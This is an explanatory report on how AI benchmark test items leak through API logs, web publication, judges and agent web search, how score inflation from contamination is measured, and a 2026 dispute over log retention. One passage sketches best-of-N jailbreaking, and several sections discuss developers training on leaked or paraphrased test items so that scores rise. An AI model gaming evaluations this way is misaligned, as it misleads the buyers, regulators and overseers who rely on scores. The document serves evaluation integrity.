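# Single-use test items in AI evaluation: how secrecy is lost, protected and budgeted

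## What an unseen test item is and how it gets used up

A single-use test item is a question or task that measures an AI model's ability only while the model and its developer have not seen it. Each time an evaluator gives the item to a model, someone outside the evaluator's control may read or store it, and a developer who has the item can train the next model on it. The supply of unseen items therefore shrinks as evaluators use them.

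An *item* is one question or task together with its answer key or grader. The key or grader is part of the item because a response can't be scored without it. For a multiple-choice question, the key is a letter. For a programming task, the grader is usually a set of automatic checks that run the model's code, and for an essay it may be a second language model using a marking scheme. A *form* is a set of items that an evaluator gives together as one test. A named form that many people reuse is usually called a benchmark.

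GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses it to show how a benchmark's target ability, task and metric fit together. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for testing models on hidden questions, gives each item a 1 if the model's output matches the label and a 0 otherwise, then divides the sum by the number of items. A model that matches the label on 120 of 200 items has an accuracy of 60%.

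### How questions reach a model

Most commercial models run on computers that the developer controls. An outside evaluator reaches them through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs exchange text. To give such a model a 200-item test, the evaluator sends at least 200 requests, each containing the full text of a question. The evaluator grades the replies itself, so it can keep the answer key private. But as Rajore and colleagues point out, the model's owner sees every query, so the evaluator has to trust the owner not to train on them. With an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters the developer has published, the evaluator can download the model and run the whole test on its own computers.

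Training data is the text a model learns from. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it collected by web crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically), and then train it further on smaller, chosen collections, which is called fine-tuning. Training changes the model's parameters so that its output more closely matches the text in the data. If that text includes a test question and its answer, the model may later reproduce the answer without working it out.

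*Contamination* is the presence of an item, its answer or a close variant in a model's training data. Variants count because a model that learned an answer from one wording can reproduce it for another. Rajore and colleagues mention multilingual tests whose items are translated from English. A model that trained on the English original may recover the answer in another language even if the translation never appeared in its data.

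*Exposure*, which comes before contamination, is any event that lets someone outside the evaluator's control read or store an item. It does not always lead to contamination, since a company may store a record of API calls and later delete it without using it for training. But the evaluator can seldom find out what happened to the record, and so has little reason to keep calling the item *unseen*. An item is unseen only if neither the model under test nor its developer has had access to it.

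### Why a score is a claim about other questions

People who test a model on 200 problems mainly want to know how it would do on the thousands of similar problems the test leaves out. Bean and colleagues describe the items of any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and the choice of sample limits what conclusions the score can support. Their example is AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with large numbers.

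The US standards agency NIST distinguishes two readings of a score in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a February 2026 report. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the evaluator might have drawn other questions. In data from 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

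Contamination breaks the link between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and error bars do not correct for this. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which questions were drawn, but it assumes that the model would treat the drawn and undrawn questions alike. Once a model has trained on the drawn questions, that assumption fails, and the benchmark accuracy can be correct while the generalized accuracy that readers infer from it is wrong. Secrecy alone does not justify the inference either. AITE, a testing programme that NIST set up in 2026, keeps its test data away from developers, but NIST still warns in its *FAQs* on the programme that readers should not expect similar results on new data and tasks.

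### The score as a credential

People act on these scores without rerunning the tests. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and adopters use them to judge whether it can take over particular tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Scores also affect developers. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, note that the top place on a leaderboard can bring a developer attention and investment, and a poor grade on a safety test may carry a penalty.

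A test result in this role works much like a professional licence. According to *Educational Measurement* (2026), the purpose of licensing and certification is to protect the public by ensuring that practitioners have at least a minimum level of competence. A patient cannot test a surgeon's skill, so they rely on the exam being hard to pass without it. If the questions circulate beforehand, people can pass without the skill, and the certificate no longer shows who is competent. Similarly, if a model's developer may have had the questions, a buyer who sees only a high score cannot tell whether it reflects ability or familiarity with the questions. Developers who never used the questions also lose, because their scores become just as hard to believe.

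This is why public bodies are interested in keeping some questions private. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to consider contamination risk when they choose a test and notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces that risk. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

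### Three ways a test wears out

The most obvious way test items get used up is exposure. Someone reads or stores the items, they end up in training data, and scores rise without a matching rise in ability. OpenAI came to suspect that something similar had happened with SWE-bench Verified, a coding test built from public software projects.

A test can also wear out without anyone reading its items. If developers repeatedly use scores from the same test to choose or tune their models, the scores drift upwards. This is called *adaptive overfitting*, and it is also a failure of secrecy because each score reveals a little about the hidden questions.

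*Saturation* means that the best models' scores can no longer be told apart. It can happen even when every question is still secret, because the models may have become good enough to answer them all. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically alike and their scores approach the highest level that the test seems to allow. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. The paper's threshold for high saturation is 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 reached that threshold.

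That count is less certain than it looks. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error from the square root of the number of items, which makes it larger than the usual formula would. With the full number of items, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The index can also be high when all the top models are stuck at a low score.

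The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. The sample included only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect, since hiding the questions doesn't stop models from improving. An evaluator who sees scores bunch near the top should therefore find out whether the cause is saturation or exposure. A saturated test needs harder questions, while new questions of the same difficulty help only if the old ones were exposed.

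### How much exposed items add to a score

Let *p* be the model's success rate on unseen items, *q* its success rate on exposed ones, and *f* the exposed share of the form. The unseen part contributes (1 − *f*)*p* to the score and the exposed part *fq*. Adding them gives

observed score = *p* + *f*(*q* − *p*).

Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems it hasn't seen before and 95% of those it has, and that it has seen 20 of the 100 items on a test. It gets 48 of the 80 unseen items right and 19 of the 20 seen ones, for a score of 67%. That is 7 percentage points above its true level, enough to rank it above an uncontaminated rival whose true level is 65%.

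Inflation depends on the distance between *p* and *q*, so the same leak helps a weak model more than a strong one. If a second model with a true level of 80% has seen the same 20 items and also gets 95% of them right, it scores 83%. The measured gap between the two models is then 16 points instead of the real 20. A widely leaked test can therefore look saturated, because the leak pushes scores together.

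The formula assumes that the exposed items are about as hard as the rest and that *q* reflects the actual effect of exposure on the model, which may be small if the question appeared only once in the training data, without its answer. An evaluator who knew *f* and *q* could solve the formula for *p*, but *f* is usually unknown.

A change of exam policy at the Charité, a medical school in Berlin, came close to a field trial of disclosure. Until 2017 the school collected all exam papers after each sitting. From autumn 2017 it let students take them home and published the answers, but continued to reuse old questions. *Feedback, fairness, and validity* (Appelhaus, Werner and colleagues, 2022) followed 10,148 items over the next two years. Disclosed questions that were reused were 11 percentage points easier than at their first use. By autumn 2019 they made up 48% of an exam, so the formula predicts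 a rise of about 5 points in the average success rate. The recorded average rose by a similar amount, from 70% to a peak of 76%, though the match is rough because the peak came a term before the disclosed share reached 48% and the mix of questions varied.

### Human candidates and machines

The same Berlin data show that little leaks through human memory alone. Reused questions that no one had taken home were no easier than at first use; the average success rate on them fell by 1 point. Results from other exams are similar. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, on a British examination for physicians, reports no evidence that questions became easier on a second or third use. Tang and Schultz (2020), in *The Effect of Repeat Exposure to Simulation Based Items*, studied people who retook a professional licensing exam and met some long case-study tasks again. Those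 who retook it in the next exam window improved by 0.25 units of estimated ability on the repeated tasks and by 0.20 on new ones, so most of the gain did not come from having seen the task before.

The evidence is mixed on how much seeing a test item once helps people who see it again. *Does Retest Effect Impact Test Performance of Repeaters in Different Subgroups?* examines a certification and licensure test on which people who took the same form twice tended to gain more than people who got a different form the second time. Even so, over a third of responses on the repeated form were wrong both times. *The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items* finds that repeaters on a medical certification exam went from wrong to right on about 15% of repeated questions and from right to wrong on about 11%, which looks mostly like guessing. It warns, however, that a minority may memorise questions, look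 up the answers and come back.

Testing a model through an API gives its provider the means to keep the test items. Truong and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college admission test: human candidates have limited memory and are unlikely to spread much of what they saw, whereas each API call has to contain the complete test input, which the provider may log, store or use in later training. The provider's copy is exact and does not fade as memory does. It usually lacks the answer key, but the provider can pay experts to write one or have a stronger model do it.

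The effects of seeing items in advance also spread differently among students than among copies of a model. At the University of Porto, about a fifth of the questions in each anatomy exam were repeats. Severo, Silva-Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy*, fitted a statistical model that gives each student two abilities, a true one for new questions and a second one for repeated questions the student knew in advance. These correspond to *p* and *q*. They estimated that between 1.2% and 3.7% of students knew repeated questions in advance, so the 20% repeat rate inflated very few students' marks. When a developer trains a model on 20% of a form, the model's score is inflated, and every copy of it has the same advantage in any later run of the test.

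### Why "single-use" is a matter of degree

Examination boards routinely reuse questions. *Re-using questions in classroom-based assessment*, which tracked exam questions at a medical school over five years, concludes that reuse is feasible if the school limits how often each question is reused. The Charité takes up to 80% of an exam from previously used questions, and its bank of more than 20,000 questions is too large for students to memorize. If a machine keeps a complete log of the questions it receives, the size of the bank protects only the questions that nobody has sent yet.

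An item sent once through an API can still be used for some purposes. A model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, so testing the same version on the item again gives a fair result, provided the company has not replaced the model behind the same name. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends several trials per item to average out chance variation, and the extra trials reveal nothing that the first did not. The risk applies to later models from whoever received the text. An item sent to one company remains unseen for a competitor unless the first company passes it on or it gets out another way, while an item run only on the evaluator's own disconnected machine remains unseen for everyone.

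Each use of an item thus carries some probability of exposing it. If each item sent to a company has a one-in-ten chance of being used to train its next model, the expected exposed share *f* on a second use is 10%. The model from the earlier example, whose true level is 60%, would then score 63.5% on average. That error may be tolerable for a rough ranking of models far apart in ability, but not for a test with a pass mark of 62%.

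## How test items leak: API logs, training scrapes and publication

A test item may enter training data through a company's API logs or a web page that a crawler has visited. The tested model may also leak the item if it can search the web during the test. The evaluator has some control over whether a copy is made, but almost none over what happens to it afterwards.

### What an API call leaves behind

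An API request contains the test question, the instructions around it and any attached files, and it is linked to the evaluator's account. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company may store data in abuse monitoring logs and as application state. The logs, which OpenAI uses to detect misuse, can contain prompts and responses. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if the company needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Application state is data that OpenAI must keep for a feature to work, such as an uploaded file.

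How long an item stays on OpenAI's servers depends on how the evaluator sends it. Questions sent one at a time through the company's Responses service stay for at least 30 days by default. If the evaluator uploads the test as a file, sends the questions as a batch or uses OpenAI's service for running evaluations, the copy stays until somebody deletes it.

*Zero data retention* is a provider's commitment not to store the prompts and outputs of a customer's API calls. OpenAI grants it only to customers it has approved. Zero data retention keeps their content out of the abuse logs and turns off storage in the Responses service, but it does not cover files, batches or the evaluation service. An evaluator who has it can still leave a whole test on OpenAI's servers by using the evaluation service. OpenAI may also keep encrypted intermediate data from a prompt on its processing machines for up to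 24 hours, to speed up repeated requests. It can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice.

OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but it still logs that data by default. A logged prompt can be stolen, added to a dataset by mistake or put to a new use if the company changes its policy. Outsiders can't check whether the company keeps its promises about training and retention, so the evaluator has to trust it for as long as the log exists. Zero data retention shortens that period to the time the company takes to process the call.

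The terms for a company's chat website may differ from those for its API, and researchers have not always paid attention to this. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed 255 papers that had used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to these models in the first year after release. At the time, OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on text entered on the ChatGPT website. The survey doesn't show how much of this data OpenAI used, but it does show that researchers could leak test data on a large scale just by evaluating a model.

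Sometimes a company other than the model's developer receives the test items. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, tests an open model through another public provider when the model's maker offers no API, and that provider then receives the questions. Grading can also expose items. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a language test with private items. In one part, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and language models from three providers judge the result against the original. Unless those judges run on the evaluator's own computers, all three providers receive the English source, whichever model is being tested. If a question has a fixed answer, a judge usually needs the answer key as well, which the evaluator would not send in an ordinary API call to the model being tested.

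### The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's logs

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners and Claude Fable 5 to everyone. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. From 9 June Anthropic required 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs for these "Mythos-class" models, even for customers who previously had zero data retention.

Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee could read the stored text by default. If an automatic system flagged a conversation as potentially harmful, one of a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days, except where a system had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. For customers who reached the models through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud, the retained data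 stayed with Amazon or Google.

Anthropic did not plan to train on this data. Forrester's June briefing, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, describes the retained data as not used for training. Anthropic later wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never would.

The policy nevertheless conflicted with ARC Prize's rules. ARC Prize tests commercial models by sending a semi-private set of unpublished items to outside companies' APIs, and it requires zero data retention from every provider. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 but said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld proprietary prompts,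 but two testing companies, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, published scores for the model.

On 19 August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The customer stores prompts and outputs on infrastructure it controls, and automated systems search them for patterns across many requests. If they find one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert but doesn't see the text. The next day a member of Anthropic's technical staff said that his company had arrived at the same solution, though The Stack, a technology news site, expected the 30-day rule to remain for Mythos-class models.

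Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September together with Claude Fable 5.1. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and alerts go to their own staff. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported this as a reversal after pressure from business customers.

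In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set a default minimum retention period of 30 days for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and the newer Fable 5.2. Eligible customers could have zero data retention only for a limited time and for their own internal business applications, and Anthropic could withdraw the offer. On Amazon's platforms, the offer for Fable 5 and 5.1 runs until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. A public benchmark may not count as an internal business application, so an evaluator would probably need a separate agreement.

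ARC Prize eventually tested the model. Its *Results* lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version. These are probably semi-private scores, because the table's scores for another Anthropic model match those labeled semi-private in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The entry gives the model's launch date, 9 June, but not the test date or terms. Under ARC Prize's rule, Anthropic must have agreed to zero data retention for the run, but neither organization's published terms confirm this.

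### Was the refusal justified?

Anthropic had a serious reason for keeping logs, because some attacks can't be detected from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. Each prompt looks merely odd on its own, so detecting the attack requires keeping the requests and comparing them. Exempting trusted customers would have left a gap, because Anthropic had also found attackers using credentials stolen from businesses.

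ARC Prize had little reason to think that Anthropic would train on its puzzles, so its caution makes more sense as a judgement about how much harm a leak would do. Suppose a tenth of the semi-private items had reached a training set and the next model solved all of them. On ARC-AGI-2, a model with a true level of 89.2% would then score 90.3%, which hardly matters. But models were still weak on ARC-AGI-3 that summer. The same leak would have lifted GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July, from 7.8% to 17%, and readers would have taken that for a breakthrough.

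If ARC Prize had waived its rule for Anthropic, every other provider could have asked for a waiver too, and a test that several companies have in their logs is much harder to defend as a neutral comparison. The only downside of waiting was a delayed score for one model.

The secrecy was useful only briefly. GPT-6, dated 2 September in ARC Prize's table, scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, so less than three months after the refusal the test could no longer separate the very best models. ARC Prize could not have known this in June, but it does plan for some loss. It acknowledges in its policy that "limited leakage over time" is possible even under zero data retention, and it releases a new version roughly every year.

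On balance the refusal was reasonable, although the risk it avoided was probably small. Anthropic's argument shows that someone must keep the traffic long enough to compare requests, but not that it must be the model's developer. Within three months, both companies had announced systems in which the customer keeps it. That option did not exist in June, so ARC Prize had to choose between getting a score and keeping its items secret.

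The log-retention rule puts tests of dangerous capabilities at greater risk of leaking than abstract puzzles. Misuse classifiers are built to flag text such as a question about how to attack a computer network. A flagged question can stay in the logs beyond 30 days, and a human reviewer may read it. Evaluators with such items have more reason than ARC Prize to insist on customer-held logs or an enclave, a sealed computing environment that neither side can look into.

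### Items on the open web

Publication exposes an item to everyone at once. Burkert and colleagues write that test items on the web are liable to end up in the training data of later models. An evaluator can sometimes detect the contamination but cannot undo it, and the risk grows as the test ages, partly because copies multiply. A crawler may visit a public code repository the day after the evaluator uploads a test, and other users may already have copied the repository into their own accounts. Deleting the original does not remove those copies.

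Some items are already public when a test's makers choose them. SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that OpenAI came to distrust, takes its tasks from problems that programmers had reported and fixed in public software projects. Each fix, which serves as a reference answer, was online before the test existed, so the test's makers could keep secret only which tasks they had selected.

Evaluators also leak items when they publish results. A transcript of a model's attempt normally repeats the question, and research papers often print a few items as examples. The usual remedy is to set aside some items for publication. M-GATE releases only illustrative examples that do not count towards the score. ARC Prize posts task-level model outputs and scores only for its public tasks.

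Discussion pages are harder to control because the evaluator doesn't write them. Someone who finds a question interesting may post it on a forum, where others solve it and explain the solution. Such a page can teach a model more than the original file because it contains the reasoning as well as the answer. It may also omit the test's name, so a developer trying in good faith to remove test data can't find the page by searching for that name.

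Paraphrased test items are also hard to detect, even when the developer has the original test to compare with. The simplest way to clean training data is to delete any document that shares a long run of words with a known test item. A question with new names, numbers or sentence order passes this check, but a model can still learn the same solution from it. In July 2026 a report described a model trained on reworded questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A filter that looks for GPQA's original sentences would miss these questions. Rewording alone does not prove that a developer intended to cheat, since the developer may buy or generate practice questions without knowing that they are based on a test.

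### Leaks during the test

A model that can use the web while it takes a test may find the answers there. If a public page contains a question and its solution, the agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps using tools) can copy the solution, and its score then measures its ability to search. Cleaning the training data doesn't prevent this, because the model can find the solution even if its training data contained no trace of the test.

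An agent that searches the web can also leak the question, because it usually has to put part of the question into a query, which the search company can store. ARC Prize keeps web search switched off in its tests because it "could leak Semi-Private data to the web". Zero data retention does not prevent this kind of leak. According to OpenAI's documentation, data sent to third-party services over a network falls under those services' own retention rules. An evaluator may therefore have a strict agreement with the model's developer but none with the search company or the websites the agent visits.

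Evaluators can switch search off for abstract puzzles, but not for a test of online research. OpenAI's search tool has an offline mode that uses stored pages instead of the live internet, which should keep queries from reaching outside websites. The stored pages may still contain the answers, so the evaluator has to block or check for those separately.

Software around the model can also leak items. Outside developers who enter ARC Prize's verified leaderboard submit code that will run on semi-private items. ARC Prize first reads the code to check that it doesn't log sensitive information or call unknown APIs, and it rarely verifies an entry that would send data to an API it doesn't trust.

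Leaks through an agent's web use are easier to notice than most because they happen while the evaluator is running the test. An evaluator who records every query the agent makes and every page it opens can find the exposed items the same day and stop using them. Evaluators have no comparable record for leaks through API logs. The best available evidence is indirect, such as a rise in scores on the hidden items relative to public items of known difficulty, and it appears only after a new model is released.

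| Route | Who learns the item | How fast | Can the evaluator notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API call with ordinary logging | The developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model | At once; the log usually lasts about 30 days | No, except through later scores |
| API call with zero data retention | The same company, while it processes the request | At once; no lasting copy if the company keeps its promise | No |
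| Uploaded file, batch or hosted evaluation service | The provider | At once; the copy lasts until someone deletes it | The evaluator can see and delete the file, but can't see who has used it |
| Chat website | The provider, possibly with permission to train | At once | Only if the evaluator's own staff did it |
| Language model as judge | The judge's provider, often with the answer key | At once | The evaluator knows that it sent the item, but not what happened next |
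| Public repository or paper | Anyone, including crawlers | At the first crawler visit; scores change with the next trained model | Publication is visible, copying mostly is not |
| Discussion page | Anyone, often with a worked solution | Whenever someone posts it | Sometimes, by searching for the exact wording |
| Paraphrase in training data | The developer, perhaps without knowing the source | With the next trained model | Seldom |
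| Answer found online during the test | The model under test | Within the same run | Yes, from a record of the pages it opened |
| Question sent to a search engine | The search company and possibly the sites visited | Within seconds | Yes, from a record of the queries |

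## How much a leak inflates scores

Evaluators can rarely tell directly whether a leaked item reached a training set, so researchers infer it from the model's behavior. Some compare the model's scores on the exposed test with its scores on fresh questions. Others try to get the model to reproduce text that it could have learned only from the test. The rest deliberately add test items to the training data of their own models, so that they know the size of the leak.

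### Comparing a public test with a fresh twin

A *twin test* is a new, unseen test that matches an existing public test in content and difficulty. A model that has not been exposed to the public test should score about the same on both, so a lower score on the twin suggests that exposure raised the public score.

The best-known twin is GSM1k, which Scale AI, a data company, made for the GSM8K maths benchmark. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) report that human annotators wrote 2,108 problems, of which 1,205 remained after quality checks and a final selection to make the answers similar in size to GSM8K's. When people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Under time pressure, annotators solved about as many problems from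 each set. Two language models older than GSM8K also scored about the same on both.

Some newer models scored lower on the twin than on GSM8K, by up to 8 percentage points. Later papers sometimes quote a drop of 13%, as *NitiBench+* (2026) does. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the twin at almost every model size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was moderate, so memorisation was probably only part of the cause.

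The leading models may have been contaminated even though they showed no gap. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. They lean towards the view that a strong enough model solves new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. If so, *q* − *p* in the earlier formula is close to zero for such a model, and even a large exposed share *f* adds almost nothing to its score.

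In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) set a formal standard for how closely a new test set must match the original. They wrote a counterpart to part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and called it a retro-holdout because they made it after the original was public. It had to pass four checks: models older than TruthfulQA had to score similarly on both sets, a text classifier had to be unable to tell which set an entry came from, human readers had to be unable to do so either, and the entries had to be similar in meaning by a numerical measure. They then tested 20 models, and some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. GPT-4 scored 11 points higher.

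Passing those checks does not prove that the two sets are equally hard. For two of the three older models, the difference in difficulty had a margin of 7 to 8 points, so a twin several points harder than the original could have passed. That would explain part of GPT-4's 16-point gap, but hardly all of it.

For coding tests, researchers now often alter the existing tasks. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the software projects behind SWE-bench Verified by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewording the problem, but kept the bug and the grading tests the same. Four models' scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the problem statement lowered scores by at most 2 points.

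To check that the disguise did not simply make the tasks harder, they applied it to 110 tasks newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the same model had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and a loss of that proportion here would have been only four or five tasks. The disguise also hides things a model may legitimately know, such as where Django, a popular web framework, keeps its files, which programmers who work with Django want a model to know.

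*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a newer comparison on 89 coding tasks using MaxxBench, which changes a task's requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The comparison has no clean model, so some of the drop may come from the changed tasks being harder.

A benchmark's makers can avoid most of the matching problem by setting aside a comparable set of items before release, as *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends. NitiBench+, a test of Thai law, has a hidden test split and a public validation split, and each of 13 models scores within 0.16 points of its hidden-split score on the public one. If a later model did much better on the public split, the gap would need explaining. This baseline matters because chance alone could make one split a few points easier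 for every model. On *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use with 500 public and 500 private tasks, most models score higher on the public half, by up to 9.6 points. Its makers treat these gaps as a reason to look further, not as proof of memorisation.

Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff doesn't require a matching second test, but the result depends on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) made two kinds of question from research papers. Scores fell after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions, but not on multi-step questions written by a language model. Steady scores across the cutoff therefore don't rule out contamination. ArxivRoll makes its questions from new papers and computes a "rugged score" from the difference between a model's scores on public and fresh questions.

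### Probing for memory

Statistical tests for memorised text often need word probabilities that many commercial APIs do not return. An evaluator can instead try to get the model to recite the test item. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of this kind. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark after the audit.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the human-written fix and the grading tests. It then had up to 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information each reply contained. A second judge checked cases of strong contamination to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

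All three models reproduced material from some tasks. GPT-5.2, given a fragment of one task's description, produced the exact fix, including the class and method names. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change in an astronomy package and quoted the programmer's comment above it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the new pattern for validating usernames.

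OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's staff considered almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which was not clearly specified in the task description. The parameter and the Django version that introduced it both appeared in the model's written reasoning. If all 31 solutions came from memory, they would account for 6.2 percentage points of GPT-5.2's score on the 500-task test.

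Reciting a task proves that a model has seen it, but does not show how much the leak raised the model's score, because the model may be able to solve the problem without remembering the answer. OpenAI published examples of recital but did not report how many tasks each model could recite. It also did not release its labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

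The same announcement also reported flaws in the tasks. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the remaining flawed tasks had other faults. The roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark. If a model without inside knowledge fails all of them, it cannot score above 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

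Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much models recall of SWE-bench Verified. Human experts revealed each task description piece by piece, without showing the code, and looked for details that the model had not been given. Every model produced such details on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is better evidence of recall, because models can often guess file names. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time on projects outside it.

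*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested for leaks with less guesswork, by giving base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) a test question and letting them keep writing after they answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. In one HumanEval problem, it reproduced a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K.

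The researchers then marked every recited item wrong and called the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among four models. But the fall does not measure inflation, since the adjustment also takes away credit for items the model could have solved anyway. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score dropped from 100% to 3.7% even though it got every unrecited item right, because those items made up only 3.7% of the benchmark.

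The GSM8K figures allow a better estimate. ERNIE solved about 92% of the problems it could recite and 86% of the others. The formula then gives an inflation of 0.80 × 6, or about 5 points, whereas the Anti-Hack score subtracts 74. The true figure could well be higher, because the model may also have trained on the other problems without being able to recite them exactly.

### Leaking items on purpose

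The word-matching filters that developers use to clean training data miss *semantic duplicates*, which have the same content as a test item in different words. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for them in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They converted test items and training text into lists of numbers that represent meaning, picked out the closest matches, and had a language model judge which were duplicates.

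The search covered all of the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the data from earlier stages. It still found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of a set of CodeForces competition problems. Many of these duplicates may not be leaks. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written without seeing the test. The search also found ordinary contamination. One training set contained exact copies of 70% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic.

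To measure the effect, the researchers used MuSR, a reasoning test for which they had found no duplicates in Olmo's data. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by rewritten versions of 125 MuSR items. The contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on those 125 items, and 10 to 11 points higher on another 125 MuSR items that had not been leaked in any form. On a different test of detective puzzles, scores stayed flat or rose modestly.

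Twin tests miss part of this inflation, because the leak also raises the twin's score. A twin made of the unleaked MuSR items would have shown only 3 to 6 points of it. Whether the rest counts as inflation depends on how people use the score. The models did get better at MuSR-style problems, so the twin's score would correctly predict how they do on more of them, but it would mislead a reader who takes MuSR as a measure of general reasoning.

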